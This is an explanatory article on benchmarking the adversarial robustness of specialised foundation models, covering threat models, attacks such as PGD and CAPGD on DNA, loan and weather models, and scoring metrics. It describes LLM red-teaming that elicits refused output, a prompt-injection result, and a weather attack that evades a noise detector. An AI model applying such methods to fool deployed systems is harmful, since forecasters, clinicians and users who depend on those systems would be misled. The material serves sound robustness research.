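# Benchmarking the adversarial robustness of domain-specific foundation models: attacks, defences, metrics and reproducibility

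## What a robustness benchmark for a specialised model measures

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on broad data, a stage called pretraining, and then adapt to many tasks. The familiar ones produce text, images or video, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists medicine, law and finance among the fields that use them. A domain-specific foundation model is developed in the same way, but with data from a single field or of a single type, such as DNA, pathology slides, tables of records or time series. Its developers usually report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. A robustness benchmark measures how much of that accuracy remains when someone deliberately alters the inputs to make the model fail.

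### How people use these models

A tester first has to know how a model is applied to its task, because that determines which model is under attack and what counts as a mistake.

A laboratory typically fine-tunes a DNA model such as DNABERT-2 by continuing its training on labelled examples of one task, such as recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene. The result is an ordinary classifier that takes a sequence and outputs a label. A hospital can likewise fine-tune a model pretrained on pathology slides to detect tumours. In both cases the benchmark attacks the fine-tuned copy, so two laboratories that fine-tune the same published model differently will test different classifiers and may well get different robustness figures.

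Time-series forecasters are often used zero-shot, meaning that the user supplies the recent past of a series, such as hourly electricity demand, and the model continues it with its weights unchanged. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six forecasters in this zero-shot setting, including TimesFM and Chronos.

The input can also include labelled examples. A tabular model may receive a few hundred labelled rows along with the row it has to classify, and it infers the pattern from those examples without further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) covers test-time attacks on tabular models and defences that work through this context. An attacker could alter the row being classified or the labelled examples, so a benchmark for such models has to state which of the two the attacker can change.

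### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the model errs although the correct answer has not changed. Write f for a classifier, x for the original input, y for its correct label and x′ for the altered input. The attacker then looks for an x′ with

f(x′) ≠ y  and  d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where d is some measure of distance between two inputs and ε is the perturbation budget, the limit on the size of the change. All the altered versions that the benchmark allows make up the perturbation set. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *GenoArmory*, a benchmark for DNA models, use this same formula.

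GCTATAAAAGGC is an invented twelve-letter fragment of a promoter. Let d be the number of positions at which two sequences differ. With ε = 1, the attacker may replace one letter with any of the three others, which gives 12 × 3 = 36 altered versions to try. Suppose the classifier labels the original correctly but labels GCTATAAAAGGT, which has a new last letter, as a non-promoter. If the altered sequence would still work as a promoter in a cell, it is an adversarial example. If the attacker instead changes the third letter to get GCGATAAAAGGC, the swap damages the TATA box, a motif that helps the cell find the start of a gene, and the fragment may no longer be a promoter. A non-promoter label would then be correct, and scoring it as a failure would be a mistake. The formula can't distinguish the two cases because d = 1 in both.

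A smaller problem with the formula is that it counts inputs the model already mislabels, because x itself then meets the condition at distance zero without any attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that many papers require a correct answer on the original input, but some do not.

An attacker targeting a forecasting model has no label to flip, so they look for the altered history that moves the forecast furthest or pulls it towards a chosen shape, such as a reversed trend. The true future is unknown at the time of the attack, so Zhang and colleagues measure an untargeted attack by how far it moves the forecast from the one the model makes with the unaltered history. Their attack budget limits both the fraction of time steps that may change and the largest change at any one step.

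The budget is part of the threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Some attackers want any wrong answer and others a particular one. In malware detection, for example, a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and gradients. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the model's error, which helps the attacker choose what to change. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs and must query the model with many slightly different inputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. It uses "gray-box" for the range of partial knowledge between white-box and black-box.

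Black-box access is closer to what an outsider has, but evaluators lean on white-box attacks because a model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, and not necessarily the reverse. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) (an LLM is a large language model) argues that white-box access permits the strongest attacks and therefore the most accurate measurement. It also counts computational effort among an attacker's capabilities. A benchmark therefore needs to specify both ε and a compute budget, which caps the number of model calls or gradient computations an attack may use on one input.

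Adversarial testing of a promoter classifier can be worthwhile even if nobody wants to fool it. Carlini and colleagues give a second motive, which is to find failures too rare for ordinary testing. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding at least one failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly. This seems the stronger motive for much scientific and medical use, although finding a failure this way reveals little about how often a laboratory will encounter one.

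### Two tests that share the name "red teaming"

Security researchers borrowed the term "red teaming" for attacks on AI systems, and it now covers very different exercises. *STAR* (2024) uses it for any adversarial probing of a system, following the definition of the industry's Frontier Model Forum. Luo and colleagues use it for altering DNA sequences until a classifier's prediction flips. In *HarmBench* (2024), by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, it means writing prompts that get a language model to produce something it should refuse, such as help with a cybercrime.

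Testers report an attack success rate both when they alter inputs to flip a model's predictions and when they prompt a generative model into unwanted output, but the two rates have little in common. In the first case, the dataset supplies the correct label, and the tester compares it with the model's prediction. In the second, there is no correct answer to compare against, so a person, a rule or another model has to judge whether the generated text counts as unwanted. Mazeika and colleagues trained a classifier to do most of this judging, and it agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time.

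The limit on the attacker also differs between image classifiers and language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that a budget makes sense for image classifiers because the right answer depends on the input. The attacker has to stay close to the original image, since replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog proves nothing. A harmful answer from a language model is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so closeness to an original prompt has no obvious meaning, and researchers almost always leave the space of prompts unbounded. This allows trivial attacks, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful text already in the prompt, which technically succeed but reveal nothing of interest. Many of the language models tested this way also run behind a company's interface and change without notice, so a later team may be attacking a different system under the same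 name.

Fine-tuned classifiers and forecasters call for the input-altering test, which is the subject of most of what follows. A model that generates DNA could face either test. Anyone benchmarking such a model has to report which test they ran, because success rates are not directly comparable across threat models or objectives (*Physical AI*, 2026).

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

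Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right under every alteration in the perturbation set. An attack tries only some of these alterations. If it finds one that makes the model fail, the input is not robust, and anyone can confirm the failure by running the model once. If it finds none, the model may still fail on an alteration the attack didn't try.

Suppose a promoter classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test sequences correctly, and an attack limited to five letter swaps makes it mislabel 300 of the 900. The measured robust accuracy is 60%. A second attack under the same limit makes it mislabel another 150, which lowers the figure to 45%. Further attacks could lower it again but cannot raise it, because the 450 sequences already mislabelled under attack still count as failures. The benchmark has therefore established only that the true robust accuracy is at most 45%.

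Exhaustive search would give the exact robust accuracy, and it is feasible for very small budgets. A sequence of 300 letters has 900 variants with one swap, and a computer can check them all, so robust accuracy at ε = 1 can be computed exactly. With up to five swaps, each sequence has about 4.8 trillion variants. For the continuous budgets common with images, the variants cannot be listed, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) point out in *RobustBench* that the exact computation is NP-hard, and in practice intractable at scale, even for single-layer networks.

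Attacks also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. The attack may stop too early, start from a bad place or contain a bug. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, found five programming errors in the code of other researchers' published attacks. The model may also have gradient masking, which makes its gradients useless to the attack without making the model harder to fool by other means. Croce and colleagues describe an image classifier that kept 18.50% robust accuracy under a standard package of four attacks. When they reran one of the four on the same model with 30 random starting points instead of one, the figure fell to 7.40%.

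Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because claiming it means claiming that no attack works, and a list of failed attacks supports that claim only indirectly. This evidence is stronger when the testers tried hard to break the model. Mathematical proof can provide a lower bound on robust accuracy. A certificate proves that no alteration within the budget changes the model's answer on a given input, and the lower bound is the share of test inputs that have both a correct answer and a certificate. The gap between this bound and the upper bound from attacks is often wide, since certificates tend to underestimate robustness badly unless developers trained the model with certification in mind. Certificates also cover only the inputs they were computed for, so they give no guarantee for the next patient's slide.

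### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison is fair, in the sense used here, if only the thing being compared varies. This sense is unrelated to the treatment of different groups of people. A benchmark may compare models, attacks or defences, and each comparison must hold the other two fixed, along with the test data and both budgets.

| Under comparison | What varies | What stays fixed |
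| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | The pretrained model | Attacks, any defence, fine-tuning procedure, test data, perturbation and compute budgets |
| Attacks | The attack algorithm | Target models and their defences, test data, both budgets, the rule for success |
| Defences | The protection added to a model | The underlying model, test data, both budgets, the attacker's goal and knowledge |

Comparing models fairly requires equal attack budgets, because an attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness. If one DNA model faced an attack with 20 gradient steps and another faced 200, the first may look more robust only because the attack on it was weaker. The budget is also better counted in changed letters than in changed tokens, because DNA models split their input into tokens of different lengths, and changing one token can alter more letters for one model than for another.

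Comparisons between attacks have had similar problems. Cinà and colleagues found that papers proposing a new attack tested it and its rivals on different models, with different measures of success and different amounts of computation. Equalising computation requires counting every call to the model rather than every iteration, because some attacks call the model twice per iteration and others restart or tune their own settings along the way.

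Defences are the hardest to fit into this scheme. If the attack is always identical, a defence can score well by defeating only that attack. Carlini and colleagues consider such a test of very limited use and ask for adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs for, or at least reruns against, the particular defence. The benchmark can then fix the attacker's goal, knowledge and budgets but let the method change. This makes the tests less uniform, and two evaluators may differ in skill, but a fixed attack rewards a defence simply because the attack was not designed for it.

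A single benchmark can attempt all three comparisons if it runs every attack against every model with every defence. Missing combinations tend to invalidate the comparison, because an average over five attacks for one model and three for another mixes the model's robustness with the choice of attacks. The benchmark's designers have to decide which attacks to run, how to test the defences, which metrics to use, and which code, models and altered inputs to share so that others can look for failures the designers missed.

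## Deciding which changes to the input count

Researchers developed most methods for adversarial examples on photographs, where the usual perturbation set is easy to state: every pixel may change by at most ε, often 8/255 of the range from black to white. Such small changes keep the label correct, since a picture of a cat still shows a cat, and keep the input possible, since nearly any grid of pixel values could be a photograph. For other kinds of data, keeping changes small guarantees neither. Changing one letter can give a stretch of DNA a different function, and changing one number can turn a loan record into one that no lender could have issued.

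Whether a change to the input counts depends largely on whether the attacker alters the thing itself or only a measurement of it. An edited DNA sequence represents a different molecule, so the evaluator has to show that the original label still applies. A falsified thermometer reading doesn't change tomorrow's weather, so the correct forecast stays the same. Even when only the measurement changes, the input must still contain the evidence for the right answer. If someone edits a tumour out of a scan, the patient still has the tumour, but missing it in that image is hardly a failure of the model.

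### DNA letters

A DNA letter can't be changed slightly, as a pixel can, and replacing a single letter can change the correct label, as with the TATA box. In the protein-coding part of a gene, evaluators can use the genetic code to help tell which replacements matter. Cells read this part three letters at a time, and each triplet stands for an amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins. GAG and GAA both stand for glutamic acid, so changing one to the other leaves the amino acid the same. GTG stands for valine, and a change from GAG to GTG at one position in a haemoglobin gene is the mutation that causes sickle-cell disease.

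For a task that depends only on the protein, an evaluator could allow only swaps that leave every amino acid unchanged. This doesn't guarantee that the label still holds, because such swaps sometimes change how the cell processes the gene. Promoters and other regulatory regions have no equivalent of the genetic code to show which swaps preserve function. The evaluator can leave known motifs such as the TATA box unchanged, but the label after any other edit is a guess without laboratory data.

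### Records that have to add up

A row in a table describes an object, such as a loan or a stretch of network traffic, and its entries depend on one another. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, wrote such dependencies down as formal rules. Some features may not change at all, others have bounds or accept only certain values, and some follow from other features by a formula. If Ω stands for all the rules and δ for the change, the perturbation set contains every x + δ with

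‖δ‖ ≤ ε  and  x + δ satisfies Ω

Take an invented loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month. One of the rules for the loan dataset in that study fixes the monthly instalment I from the amount L, the interest rate R and the term T:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

This gives $332.14. Suppose a classifier predicts default whenever the instalment exceeds $300. An attack that treats the columns as independent lowers the instalment to $290 and flips the prediction. A careless benchmark would count this as a success, even though no loan with these terms has an instalment of $290. At the same rate and term, the attacker would have to request only $8,731 to get that instalment.

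Simonetto and colleagues first ran plain projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient attack, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the model's error and brings it back within the budget whenever it goes over. PGD flipped a neural network's prediction on 22.2% of loan records and on every botnet traffic record, but none of the altered records obeyed the rules. Repairing them with a mathematical solver didn't help, because either the repaired record no longer fooled the model or the solver found no valid record within the budget.

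The rules therefore have to guide the attack while it runs. Simonetto and colleagues turned each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the violation.

| Rule | Penalty | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a is at most b | a − b, or zero if that is negative | A hostname is no longer than its web address |
| a equals b | The absolute difference between a and b | The instalment matches the formula |
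| Both of two rules hold | The sum of their penalties | Any two rules of one dataset |
| At least one of two rules holds | The smaller of their penalties | An address contains no "http", or it contains a slash |

The impossible loan record has a penalty of 42.14, the gap between $290 and $332.14, if the features are in dollars.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, used these penalties to build a stronger attack called CAPGD (constrained adaptive PGD). Its objective is the model's error minus the sum of all penalties, so a step along the gradient makes a wrong prediction more likely while pulling the record towards the rules. The algorithm blends each step with the previous one, moves the candidate back inside the budget and then repairs it by recalculating any feature that a rule defines by a formula. In the loan example, the repair would restore $332.14.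 The step size starts at 2ε and halves at set checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the objective, or if the best value has stopped improving. CAPGD runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, which lowers the risk of getting stuck among impossible records.

The repair step mattered only on the loan data, where one model, TabNet, had a measured robust accuracy of 6.3% with the repair and 30.4% without it.

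MOEVA, a genetic search from the 2021 paper, needs no gradients. It begins with many copies of the original record, which already obeys the rules. In each of 100 generations, it creates 100 new candidates by mixing pairs of records and randomly altering the features that are allowed to change. It scores each candidate on the model's confidence in the original class, the distance from the original record and the total penalty, and favours candidates that no other candidate beats on all three. The combined attack, CAA, runs the fast CAPGD first and then runs MOEVA on the records CAPGD failed to break. A candidate counts as a success only if it makes the model misclassify it, stays within the budget and obeys every rule.

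The 2024 study used four datasets.

| Dataset | What a row describes | Features | Rules linking features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| URL | A web address, legitimate or phishing | 63 | 14 |
| LCLD | A loan | 28 | 10 |
| WiDS | A patient in intensive care | 186 | 30 |
| CTU | Network traffic, ordinary or from a botnet | 756 | 360 |

The number of rules listed for a dataset also varies between studies. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* lists 31 rules for WiDS and 9 for LCLD, where CAA cut two such models to 8.5% and 10.2% robust accuracy. A different rule list can change which perturbations are allowed, so a benchmark should publish the rules themselves.

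Measured robustness depended heavily on the choice of attack. On the URL data, a network called TabTransformer had 91.9% robust accuracy against an earlier gradient attack with the same penalties but a fixed schedule of step sizes. Its robust accuracy was 10.9% against CAPGD and 8.9% against CAA.

CAPGD failed against all five models on the botnet data, which has 360 rules. CAA still reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero, but left that of another model, RLN, at 94.0%. When Simonetto and colleagues doubled the number of generations in the genetic search to 200, RLN's accuracy fell below 40%, and with 1,000 generations it fell to zero. RLN had looked robust only because valid adversarial records were hard to find. Since an attack that produces an invalid record counts as a failure, strict rules raise the measured robust accuracy whenever the search is too short. The same problem appears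 in the loan data, where raising the budget from ε = 1 to ε = 5 increased TabTransformer's robust accuracy from 2.2% to 7.1%. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because the larger perturbation set contains the smaller one.

These rules ensure that an altered record is possible, but not that its original label is still correct. A borrower who asks for $8,731 instead of $10,000 may be more likely to repay, and then the new prediction would be correct. Only the budget protects the label, and the 2024 study set it at 0.5 for every dataset. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, as in the 2021 formulation, an attack can move one feature across half its range. An intensive-care patient whose vital signs moved that far could have a different chance of survival. Simonetto and colleagues also want alterations to go unnoticed by human operators, but they report that nobody had compared the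 proposed distance measures for tables with human judgement, and they chose the most established one.

### Weather observations that pass as noise

Weather measurements already contain errors whose usual size forecasters can estimate, which gives a standard for judging whether a change to the data is small. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) applies this standard in an attack on GenCast, a Google model that predicts global weather from two recent states of the atmosphere. Each state is a grid of 65,160 points with more than five million values. Weather services compute the grid by merging observations with a short-range forecast, and the difference between that forecast and the merged state is the background error.

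The attack may add noise to each variable, such as temperature at a given height, as long as the noise averages zero over the globe and its standard deviation is at most 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error. Imgrund and colleagues derived the 0.25% limit from what one compromised satellite could do. About 100 satellites feed the European system, so an average one accounts for more than 1% of the observation error, and they set the limit well below that to be cautious. After every gradient step, the algorithm subtracts the mean of the noise and scales down any noise that exceeds the limit.

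This limit applies to the noise as a whole, whereas Zhang and colleagues' budget for time series applies to each value. The attack may change every grid point or concentrate on a few. If it changed only one point, that change could reach √65,160 × 0.25%, or about 64% of the background error's standard deviation, which would still pass for an ordinary error.

Imgrund and colleagues chose 100 large population centres at random, with a random date in 2022 for each, and altered the input data from two days before that date. They counted a forecast as extreme if it deviated beyond the 99th percentile. On average, the attack needed noise of about 0.08% to forge extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05% for rain. At the full 0.25%, it added 30.7 metres per second to the forecast wind, 24.6 °C to the temperature or 221 mm to twelve hours of rain. It could also hide real events. In a rerun of Hurricane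 Katrina, it moved the forecast landfall away from New Orleans.

To find out whether anyone would notice the attacks, they took the least noise that forged each extreme event and ran a statistical test for excess variance, assuming the defender knew the natural error exactly. The test would catch about 3% of the wind and temperature attacks and 0.2% of the rain attacks. An older attack, AdvDM, needed so much more noise that the same test would catch it more than 99.9% of the time.

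So "indistinguishable from natural noise" holds for the total amount of noise. But the attack's noise follows a pattern that moves the forecast, so a test for spatial patterns or odd combinations of wind and pressure might detect it better. The attack also changes the merged grid directly. A real attacker would have to get the changes through the merging step, maintain them as new forecasts come out, and have the model's weights, which are public for many leading weather models.

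### What a clinician would notice

A budget set for photographs may not suit medical images, even though both are grids of pixels, because the finding that matters can be tiny. A nodule of 20 by 20 pixels takes up 0.04% of a chest X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so removing it barely changes a similarity score averaged over the whole image.

*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of naturally occurring image faults, sets severity with such a score, SSIM, which equals 1 for identical images. Its mildest level covers scores from 0.90 to 0.98. Erasing the nodule would leave SSIM above 0.99, so it would count as milder than the mildest fault, even though it removes the only finding a radiologist would report. Rotating the same X-ray by a few degrees would typically lower the score far more without hiding anything from the radiologist.

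A clinician would judge whether the altered image still supports the same diagnosis and whether it looks wrong enough to send back. An evaluator could measure both by mixing original and altered images and asking radiologists to read them without knowing which is which. The perturbation set would include only alterations that leave the diagnosis unchanged. Radiologists sometimes disagree with their own earlier readings, so they would have to read some originals twice to show how much disagreement is normal.

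Whether the image must also look normal depends on the threat model. Someone who sends a doctored scan to an insurer needs it to raise no suspicion. In a fully automatic screening service, perhaps nobody looks at the image.

### Checking the answer after the attack

Expert readers are slow and expensive, and language models offer a cheaper check. Lan, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) measured how much such a check changes the results in the benchmark *DecisionRobust*. They tested decision models, which take an instruction with some options and return a choice, a yes-or-no judgement or a score. These models are not specialised in one field, but the tasks range from spam filtering and customer requests to financial tables and robot sensors.

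For the text tasks, Lan and colleagues altered 1,332 samples by misspelling or swapping words, rewriting sentences, and changing sensor readings within set limits. The search, guided by a model called Jev, produced 10,093 altered inputs, which they also gave to five other models. Two outside language models then answered each altered input without seeing the reference answer, and an input passed only if both still gave that answer. The table shows the share of initially correct samples for which at least one altered input caused an error.

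| Model | Any altered input counts | Only inputs that pass the label check count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 69.7% | 36.6% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% |

The check cut measured success by two fifths to three quarters and changed the ranking. Bosun ranks first of the six for robustness without the check and fifth with it. Some attacks rarely succeeded once the check was applied. TextFooler, which replaces words with supposed synonyms, fooled Jev on 85.9% of samples in a price-forecasting task, but on only 2.8% with inputs that passed the check. For five vision models under blur, noise and similar faults, the range of measured success fell from 47–70% to 25–47%.

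Lan and colleagues built smaller test sets from these and similar candidates, favouring altered inputs that fooled several models. That choice makes the models used for selection look worse than they are, so the benchmark also includes models that played no part in the selection (24 of the 30 tested on text and 12 of the 17 tested on images). All 24 held-out text models made errors on the 141 selected text alterations, each of which had also passed human review. The lowest attack success rate was 11.4%, against GLiNER2.5-Decide-340M, but that model got only about half of the unaltered inputs right. When the attacker planted instructions in the input (prompt injection), it also gave the attacker's chosen answer 55.3% of the time.

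The label check can err in both directions. If an alteration also fools both checking models, the benchmark discards it as invalid, even if a person would still see the right answer. This may remove some of the strongest attacks. A checking model may also have memorised the answer to a public exam question and so accept an alteration that makes the question unanswerable. The checked rates are probably much closer to the truth than the raw ones, but a sample of human labels would show how close.

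### Natural faults are a different test

Blur, sensor noise and poor calibration also alter inputs, but nobody chooses them to fool the model. Several benchmarks described as robustness tests cover only these faults.

Cui and colleagues tested 40 types of image fault, of which 12 are general and 28 imitate medical problems such as metal streaks in CT scans or uneven staining of tissue. They applied these faults across eight kinds of imaging to five models that answer questions about images and two that outline organs or lesions. Nine of the 15 faults that most damaged the outlining models were medical, and a benchmark built for photographs would miss them. The faults reduced overlap with the correct outline (on a scale from 0 to 1) by an average of 0.025 in models with all weights fine-tuned, and by 0.048 in models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

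On a task that required locating a finding, MedGemma fell from 65.4% to 22.3%. Cui and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning raised accuracy on this task but reduced robustness. However, they fine-tuned the question-answering models only for this task, so the task itself may be the reason for the drop.

Satellite images have two benchmarks of this kind. In *REOBench*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) applied 12 faults, including haze, missing data and rotation, in six tasks and defined robustness through the average drop in performance over all the faults. In scene classification, the drop ranged from 3.88 percentage points for a model called VHM to 29.35 for RVSA. An average can hide large differences between faults. For example, RVSA scored 76.88% on rotated images but only 23.45% under motion blur.

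Faruk, Reza and colleagues (2026), in *RSPDBench*, object that the severities in REOBench have no connection to real sensors. They based theirs on the published specifications of the Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8 satellites. Their mildest brightness error, for example, is 3%, about what the satellites' calibration requirements allow, and their most severe is 15%. They tested seven foundation-model entries and two conventional baselines on five datasets. The models least affected by lost resolution tended to be the most affected by brightness errors, and combined faults lowered scores by up to 38 percentage points more than the worst single fault among them. On one dataset, retraining the final layer on degraded images recovered about 75% of the performance lost to noise and to mismatched spectral bands, but lost resolution still reduced the clean score by about 20%.

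None of these results shows how a model would fare against an attacker. A natural-fault benchmark averages over alterations that someone fixed without looking at the model:

average over faults c of P[f(c(x)) = y]

Robust accuracy requires the model to be right on all of them at once:

P[f(x′) = y for every x′ in the perturbation set]

An attacker's changes can move a model's output much further than random changes of the same size. Suppose a model adds up n pixel values, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and decides by the total. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about ε√n. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the sign of each change so that the effects add up, which moves the total by εn, or √n times as far. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √n is about 388. Real networks are more complicated, but gradient attacks exploit the same effect.

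The weather model GenCast outperforms the best traditional system even though its inputs always contain background error. Yet Imgrund and colleagues made it forecast a false hurricane by adding noise with a standard deviation at most 1/400 that of the background error.

The decision models in DecisionRobust show the same pattern. Among the vision models, OneJev-4B made errors on 25.4% of samples with natural faults, against 47.0% for StandardOne-8B, after the label check. Under optimised image changes, OneJev-4B's error rate was 32.4% and StandardOne-8B's was 6.2%. Lan and colleagues had computed those changes on three other models, so an attack that uses StandardOne-8B's own gradients may still succeed. Resistance to optimised changes doesn't guarantee resistance to natural faults either, since a model that withstands every tiny pixel change may still fail on a badly blurred scan that lies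 far outside the budget.

### Starting from the task's priorities

A mathematically convenient perturbation budget can include changes that never occur while leaving out common ones. Xian, Baker and colleagues, in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (2025), propose starting from the task instead. They looked at more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. For another third, the evidence was consistent performance across several datasets, which is weak evidence because nobody knows how those datasets are related.

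Xian and colleagues instead propose a robustness specification, a list of the situations that matter most for one task, which testers can turn into a few measurable tests each. For a tool that drafts reports on MRI scans, their example includes scanners from the four largest manufacturers, common imaging artefacts and images that are not MRI scans. For a pharmacy chatbot, it includes drug interactions, typing errors and requests for prescription medicines. The specification can also define when the model may refuse, for instance when an image is too poor to read. For models that read patient records, they would test misspelt or substituted medical terms before random edits within a fixed edit distance.

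Basing tests on a specification of priorities limits their cost, which matters because no hospital can test everything. It also makes the results more valid, because a tester who starts from a realistic situation is less likely to count an impossible input as a failure. However, attackers look for weaknesses that the specification's writers didn't anticipate. Results for different specifications are also hard to compare.

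Xian and colleagues consider the two approaches compatible. One way to combine them is to define the perturbation set from the task and then search it for the worst case. The satellite specifications behind RSPDBench would suit this well. An evaluator could allow any brightness error up to 3% and any shift between colour bands up to 0.3 pixels, then run an attack to find the combination that most degrades each model's performance, instead of testing only those exact values.

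## Scoring attacks so that the numbers can be compared

Suppose an attack lowers model A's accuracy from 90% to 45% and model B's from 60% to 36% on the same 1,000 test inputs. Model A is more robust if the score is accuracy under attack, but model B is more robust if the score is the share of original accuracy lost, which is 40% for B and 50% for A.

| Score | Definition | A | B | Better model |
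| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust accuracy | Share of all inputs that the model gets right under attack | 45% | 36% | A |
| Absolute drop | Clean accuracy minus robust accuracy | 45 points | 24 points | B |
| Relative drop | Absolute drop divided by clean accuracy | 50% | 40% | B |

The attack success rate (ASR) can match any of these rankings, because evaluators use different denominators. If they attack only the inputs that a model gets right before the attack, the ASR equals the relative drop, 50% for A and 40% for B. If they count every wrong answer after the attack and divide by all 1,000 inputs, the ASR is 55% for A and 64% for B. A benchmark that reports success rates, as GenoArmory does, therefore has to state the denominator.

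Robust accuracy is more useful for choosing a model because it measures how many answers remain correct under attack. The relative drop shows how much of a model's accuracy the attack removes, but it compares the models on different inputs. B's 600 correct answers may be mostly easy cases, which tend to be harder to flip. An evaluator can remove this bias by comparing A and B only on inputs that both get right, but this excludes the difficult ones.

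Both kinds of drop also favour models that ignore their input. A classifier that labels every sequence a non-promoter scores 50% on a balanced test set with or without an attack, so its drop is zero and its robust accuracy is higher than A's 45%. A benchmark should therefore report clean accuracy beside robust accuracy, along with the score of a classifier that always gives the same answer on the same data.

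### The whole curve instead of one budget

Every figure so far belongs to a single perturbation budget ε. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against all budgets in a range. Let mᵢ be the size of the smallest change that makes the model fail on input i, with mᵢ = 0 if it already fails without an attack. The curve is then

ρ(ε) = share of inputs with mᵢ > ε

and it starts at clean accuracy when ε = 0. Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed such curves so that conclusions would depend less on one choice of threshold. The area under the curve condenses it into one number. Divided by the largest budget, ε_max, the area equals

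(1/ε_max) ∫ ρ(ε) dε = average over inputs of min(mᵢ, ε_max) / ε_max

where the integral runs from 0 to ε_max. In words, it is the average size of the smallest successful change, capped at ε_max and expressed as a fraction of it.

For DNA, where the budget is a whole number of letters, the area becomes an average over budgets. Here are two invented promoter classifiers:

| Letters the attacker may change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
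| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust accuracy of model C | 92% | 80% | 50% | 15% | 3% | 1% |
| Robust accuracy of model D | 84% | 70% | 55% | 38% | 18% | 2% |

A benchmark that tests only one-letter changes would rank C ahead by 10 points, and one that tests only three-letter changes would rank D ahead by 23. At five letters both models score close to zero, and the difference between them comes from a handful of sequences. If every model in a table scores near zero, the budget was too large to reveal whether some are more fragile than others, and the evaluator should lower it until the scores spread out. The budget can also be too small, in which case the ranking mostly repeats the ranking by clean accuracy.

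The area depends on the range of budgets it covers, and changing that range can change which one leads. Averaged over budgets of one to five letters, D leads C by 36.6% to 29.8%, but over one and two letters C leads by 65% to 62.5%. It is safer to publish the curve and treat the area as a summary of it.

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that the choice of threshold and distance measure can heavily bias rankings at a single budget, and that suitable thresholds depend on the dataset. It recommends curves as the standard tool, but notes that they require a lot of computation for large models. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) computes them with minimum-norm attacks, which seek the smallest change that causes an error instead of the most damaging change within a fixed limit. These attacks can overestimate mᵢ but not underestimate it, so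 the measured curve lies on or above the true one. AttackBench uses an area of this kind to score attacks instead of models.

### Forecasts have no label to flip

To score an attack on a forecasting model, the evaluator has to measure how much worse the forecast gets. Zhang and colleagues designed a metric for this in their study of six time-series models.

The evaluation included untargeted attacks, which only push the forecast away from the original, and targeted attacks, which push it towards a transformed version of the original, for example one that is doubled, flipped upside down, drifting steadily or shifted over only a few steps. The white-box attack was PGD with 300 iterations. The stronger of the two black-box methods was SimBA, which tries small changes in one direction after another and keeps those that help. Chronos and TabPFN-TS were tested only with black-box attacks because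 they sort values into discrete bins, which makes standard gradient attacks impractical.

For a history of L time steps, the perturbation set is

S = { δ : ‖δ‖₀ ≤ rL and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

where ‖δ‖₀ is the number of changed steps and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest single change. With L = 128 and r = 0.25, the attacker may change 32 steps. By default these are the last 32, because Zhang and colleagues found that the steps nearest the forecast are the most sensitive. They multiply ε by the variance of the history to adapt it to series of different scales. But variance has squared units. If someone converts an electricity series from kilowatts to watts, the values grow a thousandfold and the permitted change, as the rule is written, grows a millionfold. The standard deviation would have been a better multiplier.

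They measure a forecast's error E mainly by the normalised mean absolute error, the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true values. Their score, the Relative Error Deviation (RED), compares the error after the attack with the error before it:

untargeted: RED = (E_attacked − E_clean) / (E_clean + c)

targeted: RED = (E_clean − E_attacked) / (E_clean + c)

The tiny constant c prevents division by zero. If an untargeted attack raises the error from 0.20 to 0.50, RED is 1.5. In a targeted attack, both errors are distances from the attacker's target, so RED is the share of the gap that the attack closes and can't exceed 1.

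Anyone reimplementing the untargeted score should check what E compares the forecast with. The published pseudocode uses the model's own clean forecast as the reference, which would make E_clean zero. But the reported scores include a slightly negative one, which is possible only if the reference is the actual future values, which the evaluator has even though the attacker doesn't.

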